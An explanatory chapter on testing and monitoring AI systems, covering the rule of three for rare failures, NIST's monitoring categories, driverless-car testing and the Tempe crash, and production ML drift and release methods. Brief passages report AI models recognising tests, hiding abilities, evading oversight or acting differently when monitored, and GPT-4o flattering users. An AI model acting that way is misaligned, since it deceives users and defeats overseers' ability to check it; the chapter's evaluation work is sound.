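# Testing, monitoring and evaluating AI systems in real-world use

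## Deployment, testing and monitoring: the basic ideas

Before deploying an AI system, developers test its abilities, behaviour or safety in pre-deployment evaluations. After deployment, they monitor it, which means measuring its behaviour and effects in use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) date deployment from when a system goes into "at least partial working operation". By that definition, a tool that only the developer's own staff use is already deployed.

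Results from before and after deployment often disagree, whether the system drives a car, reads medical scans, moves a robot arm or answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers general-purpose AI and had more than 100 expert contributors, calls this an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice. The report suggests that, more often than not, the tests make a system look better than it proves to be in use.

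### What changes between a test and real use

The most familiar difference between testing and use is in the inputs. Many tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with a scoring rule, and they contain only what their makers collected or thought of. Any difference between the data in a test and the data in use is called a distribution shift, of which there are several formal kinds. Even a well-chosen benchmark is a sample, so NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the wider population.

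Users also behave differently from testers, who usually follow a script, because users adapt to what the system gives them. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) describes a hypothetical school that adopts a chatbot and worries that teachers and pupils will start deferring to it. No single answer would reveal that problem, because it builds up over months of lessons. Users also use systems in ways that nobody planned for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users steered into posting abuse in 2016.

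A model is the trained network itself, and a system is the product that developers build around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access, content processing and links to other applications. Developers may also add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", the code that lets a model plan and use tools. Testing the model alone will miss faults in these other parts, as well as the protection that a good filter gives, so it can make the system look either safer or riskier than it is.

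Length of use matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A test that lasts minutes may reveal little about a session that lasts days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models remembered instructions less well over long sessions. It also describes sequences of actions in which each step looked acceptable but nobody would have approved the outcome.

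The last difference is the number of uses. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models (systems trained to produce text) handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that scale alone can produce failures that the tests missed, even if the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. A further complication, specific to recent models, is that some can recognise that they are being tested.

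### From the laboratory to general release

Because no single test covers all of these differences, developers usually release a system in steps. They first test it in the laboratory with benchmarks and with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. Next comes internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the system for real work. The developer may then give limited access to chosen customers or a small group of users before general release, through an app or through an interface that other companies build on. Monitoring can begin as soon as staff start using the system, and the developer should use the results to decide what to do next, since releasing in steps is meant to leave room to stop or go back.

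OpenAI used internal deployment in this way in 2026. It gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a model trained to work by itself for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added a monitor that reads the whole record of a session, and then restored limited internal access. The company concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use". OpenAI is describing its own safeguards, but it also admits that its earlier tests fell short, which makes its central claim easier to believe.

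When a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot recall those copies, and users can run them where nobody is monitoring.

The steps also overlap in practice, because developers keep updating a system after release and each update needs its own tests. Agents make the steps even harder to separate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the standard stages of design, testing and operation to fit existing standards, but warns that an agent's risks are not confined to one stage and that pre-deployment tests are poor predictors of how an agent behaves in use.

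### Why rare failures escape tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent trials. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a run with no failures is evidence against a high failure rate. If the true rate were 5%, a hundred trials would all pass less than 1% of the time.

By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

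(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, zero failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Medical researchers have used it for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and described it as valid for n above 30. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

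An AI system that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) translates test results into an expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. At 100 million uses a day, the worst case would be 300,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero.

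| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of the system's real use. For a widely used product, only real use is likely to supply that many trials.

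Developers still report finding zero failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 0.11% for the true rate. They also compared a small open model with a copy given extra training to write a security check safely. Two thousand runs of each typically produced no failures, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that it had.

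Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates with less testing. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety training, then reverse the change, pushing past the original model until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate at that point and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of directly measured rates. The method needs full access to the probabilities of both versions, which outside testers of a closed model rarely have.

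Jones and colleagues instead estimate, for each test query, the probability of a bad output, which can be above zero even when every sampled answer was harmless. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a transformed scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin for a release decision, but such forecasts are still far more informative than a count of zero bad outputs in testing.

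Both methods reduce the work of looking for rare failures, but neither ensures that the trials are drawn from real use, which is the assumption that usually fails. Testers write their own prompts or take them from a benchmark, so the 3/n limit holds only for prompts of that kind. A set of hostile attacks may exaggerate the failure rate among ordinary users, and a set of neat exam questions may understate it. The trials can also fail to be independent, since a thousand runs of one prompt reveal a good deal about that prompt but very little about others. Finally, the limit cannot be calculated without the number of trials. OpenAI, for example, reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its long-running model, but it did not give the number of sessions.

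### What monitoring measures

Real use supplies enormous numbers of the right inputs, but no correct answers to check the outputs against. Somebody has to decide what to measure and then recognise failures when they occur. In its March 2026 report, NIST tried to map this work. Staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts from universities and industry took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme.

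Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring. The table pairs each with an example and with one of the difficulties they recorded.

| Category | What it checks | Example | A recorded difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Whether accuracy has fallen because the inputs have changed | Correct answers to compare against arrive late, cost too much or do not exist |
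| Operational | The service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Speed on given hardware, and time out of service | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | People get clear, high-quality results | How well a person and the system perform together over time | Users ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones reply |
| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Signs that a model is hiding its abilities or evading oversight | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
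| Compliance | The system keeps to laws, standards and policies | Whether customers stay within the developer's acceptable-use policy | Rules change, and differ from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | The system promotes human flourishing | Whether one group suffers a harm more often than others | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case |

Human factors took up a larger share of practitioners' remarks at the workshops than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that research on human factors may be lagging behind the need for it.

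Other difficulties affect all six categories. Standard tools are hard to build because measures that suit one use often do not suit another. Logs detailed enough to reveal a fault may also compromise the user's privacy. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, and those customers cannot see inside it. New versions and features arrive faster than human reviewers can check them. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and competition gives them reasons to move on quickly. Monitoring also costs money, particularly for long agent tasks, and needs staff whom many organisations struggle to hire. Participants disagreed or were unsure about basic matters, including who should monitor a system, how often, and who must act when monitoring finds a problem.

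The main finding is that everyone consulted agrees monitoring is necessary, but the field still lacks validated methods, established good practice and shared terms. The evidence for this is limited. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the people who attended had an interest in the subject. The literature search stopped in June 2025. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but not to how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does.

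Later events support it, at least on vocabulary. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework for assessing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

Without agreed criteria, two competent analyses of the same system can also reach conflicting conclusions. Vadlamani and colleagues, who adopt NIST's six categories, cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and further monitoring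 could not have settled which one to use.

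## Driverless cars on test, 2009 to 2018

Driverless-car developers ran into the problem of rare failures years before chatbot makers did. Google's self-driving project started in 2009 and tested its cars on public roads in six American states. Google and its later rivals relied on safety drivers, trained people who sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over when the software fails. California opened a permit scheme for such tests in 2014 and required companies to report any collision within ten days. By July 2020, 62 companies held permits, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

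Developers cited the distance their cars had driven as evidence of safety, and some presented it to Congress. Their California reports for 2014 to 2018 add up to about 3.7 million miles, of which Google drove 73%, according to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023). Such a total is weak evidence of safety on its own. *The New AV Challenge* (2018), from the US research organisation RAND, criticised companies for publishing their mileage without disclosing the weather, traffic density or time of day.

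### Disengagement reports

California also required each company to file a yearly report of its disengagements, the moments when the car stopped driving itself and a human took over. Under the California Code of Regulations, the company had to explain in plain language what caused each disengagement, state whether the driver or the software had initiated it, and give the miles driven each month.

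*Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, used the resulting figures to compare Waymo (the company that Google's project became) with the parts maker Delphi. Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. Delphi had 178 in 3,125 miles, or one every 18. The reports cannot support the conclusion that Waymo's software was almost 300 times better, even though its disengagement rate was almost 300 times lower.

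One reason is that the companies drove in different conditions. A car on quiet suburban streets will need less help than one in a city centre, and the reports did not record the type of road, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. Companies also counted takeovers differently, and some left out those they considered unnecessary. They did not have to report tests in other states, on private tracks or in simulation, according to CollisionWeek, so a company could do its hardest testing elsewhere.

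The count also combines very different events, from a nervous driver taking over early to one narrowly preventing a crash. Waymo's simulations suggested that only about one in five of the takeovers its drivers initiated would otherwise have ended in a collision. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that people's ability to supervise a car also varies as the software improves, so even one company's trend is hard to interpret.

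A low disengagement count can even come from worse behaviour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described this problem in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A developer could cut its disengagements by letting the software stay in control in riskier situations, and would then report fewer than a more cautious developer whose software handed over at the first sign of trouble.

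The disengagement reports did have some value for finding faults, because an engineer can use a list of causes without comparing it with another company's. The Robot Report broke down Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, of which 19 followed an unwanted manoeuvre, 16 a perception error and 13 a hardware problem.

California eventually gave up the measure. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Under the replacement rule, a company reports a takeover only when a malfunction has stopped the software from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and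 Transit* (2026). Developers had asked for the change and were not neutral, but independent researchers had been making the same criticisms for years.

### How many miles would be enough?

Even if a company reported its miles perfectly and its cars never needed help, it would still have to show that the cars were as safe as human drivers. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to prove this.

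Their starting point was the American road-death rate. In 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. The rule of three applies here with miles as the trials. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human one, the distance they must cover without a death is 3 (more exactly, 2.996) divided by the human rate per mile:

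n ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock then imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. All the test driving reported in California from 2014 to 2018 came to 3.7 million miles, little more than 1% of that distance. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.04 deaths over 3.7 million miles, so even a test fleet with no deaths provided almost no evidence about its death rate.

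Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer takes much longer. If H is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate, the distance needed is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the test requires about 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100. Without the 0.842, the test requires 5 billion miles, or 225 years, but it would miss a real improvement half the time.

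Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are far harder to prove. A car that was 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths and need less driving, as Kalra and Paddock's figures for 95% confidence show:

| Event, with the human rate per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | To measure the car's own rate to within 20% | To show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' |
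|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The argument's main assumption is that the failure rate is the same for every mile, which makes sense only if the software stays the same. No developer would freeze its software for 12 years. Strictly, each update restarts the count of miles, because a new version can bring new faults. A developer may reasonably believe that an update has made the car safer and that the old miles should still count, but it needs other evidence for that belief.

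The formula also requires miles driven without human intervention. When a safety driver is on board, a clean record reflects the performance of both the driver and the software. Developers can only estimate afterwards what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

Test fleets are also hard to compare with human drivers. The national rate covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. A test fleet usually works within a narrower operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driverless car is meant to work. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock treated it as known and fixed, and acknowledged that this made their distances too short.

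Using more cars would shorten the test, but putting thousands of unproven cars on the road is already deployment, and the test was meant to decide whether to deploy them. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimates that testing would take about six weeks with 10,000 cars, instead of 12 years. Kalra accepted that this would be deployment, calling widespread deployment "the true test" and warning that very strict standards might prevent it from ever happening. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

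The NTSB was less willing to let developers learn on the road. In December 2018 it told the US Department of Transportation that developers' road tests "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that system safety should be defined before any pilot began. The two positions agree that test miles cannot prove a car safe in advance, but differ over how much other evidence the public should be able to demand first.

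### Substitutes for miles

Simulation was the most flexible substitute. A developer can run a dangerous scene thousands of times, with small changes, without hurting anyone. But a simulator contains only the behaviour and sensor faults that its makers put into it. When Volvo simulated a real pedestrian crash in 2018, for example, it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a steady speed.

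Closed-course tests use a car's real brakes and sensors, and testers can send a dummy into its path at a chosen moment. This avoids some of the guesswork of simulation, but each run takes time and covers one scenario that testers have already thought of, so a car that passes every test may still fail in a situation they didn't stage.

Other researchers looked for more frequent events that could stand in for deaths. In the summer of 2017, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND to work on measuring safety, according to RAND's *Safe Enough*. The result was *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), by Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues. Their framework included traffic violations, disengagements and "roadmanship", which includes following distance and near misses. The researchers wanted measures that were valid, feasible, reliable and hard to manipulate, according to Occupational Health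 & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018).

Disengagements fail the last of those requirements, and it is hard to show that the other measures are valid. Nobody can confirm that a car with few near misses will also kill few people until there is enough data on deaths, and that data is missing. Minor crashes can also differ in kind from fatal ones. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind, which gave little warning of the fatal crash that followed.

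### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo driven by software, with one safety driver on board, whom Uber called an operator. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's logs, several cameras and the operator's phone records. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

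| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
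| 1.2 | A bicycle directly ahead | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle directly ahead | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

Two design choices explain most of the table. Every time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also could not assume that a person away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road.

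The braking rules then used up the remaining time. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

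The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its assumption of perfect sensors favoured the factory system. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, produced better evidence by restaging the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model. The car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

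Uber was therefore relying on the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for creating the conditions for it. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, an effect known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, although other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the video. The checks it made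 between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because she was impaired by drugs. Neither excuses the test design, since a car on city streets will meet people who cross carelessly.

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also changed its own software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake in an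 emergency without the one-second delay. Uber also set up a separate safety department. In the company's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, but engineers had already studied that crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

Changes outside Uber were less thorough. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018 that asked for a second person in the car, or extra training for a single operator, at speeds above 25 miles an hour. Applying for a permit there was voluntary, although all six developers testing in the state applied. The federal road-safety agency asked developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them, and only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019. The NTSB recommended that the agency require and evaluate the assessments. Arizona had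 still not changed its rules for cars with an operator on board, so another company could legally test there as Uber had.

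## Monitoring machine-learning systems in production, 2014 to 2021

Most machine-learning failures are much harder to notice than the crash in Tempe. A model that filters spam or predicts which adverts people will click learns from past data, so its predictions can get worse as the world changes, even while its servers keep running without errors. By the mid-2010s, internet companies were running many such models, and their engineers began to write down how to monitor them.

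### Failures without an error message

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), an influential early account by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, expanded a workshop paper from the year before. "Technical debt" is programmers' term for the extra work that rushed programming creates later. The Google engineers argued that machine-learning systems accumulate more of it than ordinary software because they have all the usual maintenance problems and several new ones caused by their dependence on data.

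A model weighs its inputs together, so a change to one can alter how it uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if another team's software supplies a model with a figure that is always too high, the model learns to allow for the error. When that team corrects the figure, the model's predictions get worse, although nobody has changed the model. Ordinary software tests are unlikely to catch this, since every component still works as its programmers intended.

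Sculley and colleagues therefore called for live monitoring and suggested three starting points. Engineers can compare predictions with outcomes, for example by checking that about 2% of adverts get clicks when the model predicts 2%. This check is useful but weak, because a model that predicted the average for every advert would pass it. Engineers can also limit how often a system may take an action, such as marking messages as spam, and investigate when it reaches the limit. Finally, they should monitor the sources that supply the model's data. Some responses need to be automatic, because people may react to an alert too late. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code in its system.

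Two years later, another group at Google turned this advice into a checklist. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) set out 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score was the lowest of the four section totals, so a team could not make up for poor monitoring with careful data tests.

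Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no test had been adopted by more than 80% of them. One team had no way to notice if its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country. Several others assumed that a larger system supplying their data or delivering their predictions would detect any problem.

Companies often compute the same input with one piece of code in training and another in live use, and small differences between the two can spoil the predictions. To find this "training/serving skew", engineers log a sample of production traffic, recompute the inputs with the training code and check that the values are identical. This was one of the least used tests, although the engineers considered it perhaps the most important and skew had caused problems for many teams. The interviews are good evidence of what teams at one company neglected, but they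 do not show that teams with higher scores had fewer failures.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Engineers can fix skew because it is a fault in their own code, but they cannot stop the world from changing. Let x stand for a model's input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y for the correct answer, or label, such as the patient's true diagnosis. P(x) and P(y) describe how common each input and each answer is. P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of shift:

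| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example | What engineers can detect without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | A clinic starts to see older patients | The change in inputs |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | Flu becomes more common in winter | Usually a change in inputs and predictions |
| Concept drift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | New guidelines change which patients count as having a condition | Nothing, if the inputs stay exactly the same |

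Concept drift cannot be detected without labels because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the mix of predictions stays the same too, even if half the predictions are now wrong.

Label shift leaves more of a trace. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have flu and 10% of those who do not. If a share π of patients have flu, the share it flags is

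0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

When 20% of patients have flu, the model flags 26% of them. If the flagged share rises to 34%, the formula implies that 30% now have flu, without requiring doctors to confirm any cases. But this calculation works only if flu still appears the same way in the model's input data.

Real changes rarely fit one category. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out that a disease can become more common while mutations or partly effective vaccines also change its symptoms. The 90% and 10% rates would then be out of date, and detecting this would require new labels.

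### Measuring a change in the inputs

To look for a change in P(x), engineers compare the inputs from testing with those from use. Credit analysts often do this with the population stability index (PSI), which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes as the most widely used measure of its kind. The analyst divides one input into groups, takes each group's share in testing (q) and in use (p), and adds up the following over all the groups:

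PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Suppose first-time borrowers made up half of a lender's test cases, but make up 70% of its applicants in use. The other group, returning borrowers, has fallen from 50% to 30%. The index is

(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

A common rule of thumb is that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one, and values in between mean a small one. The split above therefore counts as a small change. These cut-offs are conventions, and others exist. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, classes a change as significant above 0.2. A 72/28 split, with an index of about 0.21, would be significant under that cut-off but small under the rule of thumb.

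Fixed cut-offs also do not account for sample size. With 20 applicants, a split of 14 to 6 gives an index of 0.17, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. With 2,000 applicants, chance would almost never produce a 70/30 split. The index also becomes infinite when a group is present in one sample and missing from the other. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a partial remedy by deriving a standard error for the index, so analysts can test whether a value is larger than chance would explain.

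Even a change that is certainly real may do no harm. Suppose the lender's model is right for 98% of first-time borrowers and 80% of returning ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 89%. If either group grows to 70% of borrowers, the index is 0.17, but accuracy rises to 92.6% if that group is first-time borrowers and falls to 85.4% if it is returning ones.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same thing in experiments with images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and gave it distorted ones. Moving the digits within the frame was arguably the least serious distortion to a human eye, but the only one that consistently harmed the network's accuracy. In a second experiment they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. An alarm based only on the inputs could have gone off for all of these distortions.

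Monitoring more inputs produces more false alarms. If engineers test 100 inputs and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, they should expect five false alarms per check even when nothing has changed. Input monitoring is still useful because it is fast, needs no labels and often exposes broken data. Breck and colleagues called it "the first line of defense". An alarm is a good reason to investigate and check the model's results before retraining it.

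Newer systems have the same weakness. In October 2026, the panellists in InfoQ's *AI in Production* discussed silent failures in AI agents and drift in embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of text.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A model can also behave unexpectedly because the test did not specify how it should behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on data held back for testing but differ in other ways that matter.

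*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes for general readers an experiment in which researchers trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. All 50 models scored almost the same on the standard test. On some tests with blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded images, their scores varied by orders of magnitude more. A model that did well with one kind of damage did not necessarily do well with another.

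They found similar differences in medical models. Models that detected eye disease in retinal photographs varied more than the standard test suggested when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. For models that classified skin conditions, the random seed affected accuracy on particular skin types, although overall accuracy was stable.

These results matter for monitoring because many companies retrain their models regularly. Each retraining can produce a model with the same score as the last one but different weaknesses, so an unchanged score is not enough to approve it. D'Amour and Heller recommend stress tests for each important condition, such as a new camera. Their experiments provide strong evidence that hidden differences exist, but less evidence of how often those differences harm users.

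### Releasing a new version

Software companies have several ways to release a new model in steps. The most cautious first step is a shadow deployment, in which engineers run the new version on live inputs and record its outputs while users still receive the old version's. Users don't see the new version's mistakes, although the company processes their data a second time. Engineers can find crashes, slow responses, missing inputs and cases where the two versions disagree, but they need labels to tell which version is right, and they can't learn how people would react to the new one. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot, because after the first reply the user is responding to the old version, and the new one is continuing a conversation it did not have.

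In a canary release, engineers give the new version to a small share of users and increase the share if the version works well. The name comes from the canaries that miners used to detect gas. Breck and colleagues recommended canary releases partly because a model that passed every laboratory test may fail to load if the software that runs it is older than the software that trained it.

A canary release limits how many people a fault can affect, but it also limits what engineers can learn. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. After a day without a failure, the rule of three would still allow for up to 300 failures a day in a full release. A canary release that lasts a few days will also miss harm that builds up over months.

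Engineers use A/B tests to find out which version of a system gives better results. They assign users to the old or new version at random, so any difference beyond chance must come from the versions and not from differences between the users. Breck and colleagues suggested two less obvious uses. A team can give some users an older model to learn how quickly its predictions go out of date, or a deliberately weakened model to check that a worse score in the laboratory leads to worse results in use.

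A/B tests expose more people than canary releases do, because small differences are hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 1.1%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the number of uses needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.011 × 0.989) / 0.001² ≈ 129,000

An A/B test also compares versions only on what the company has chosen to measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its A/B test, but the company withdrew it days later because it flattered users.

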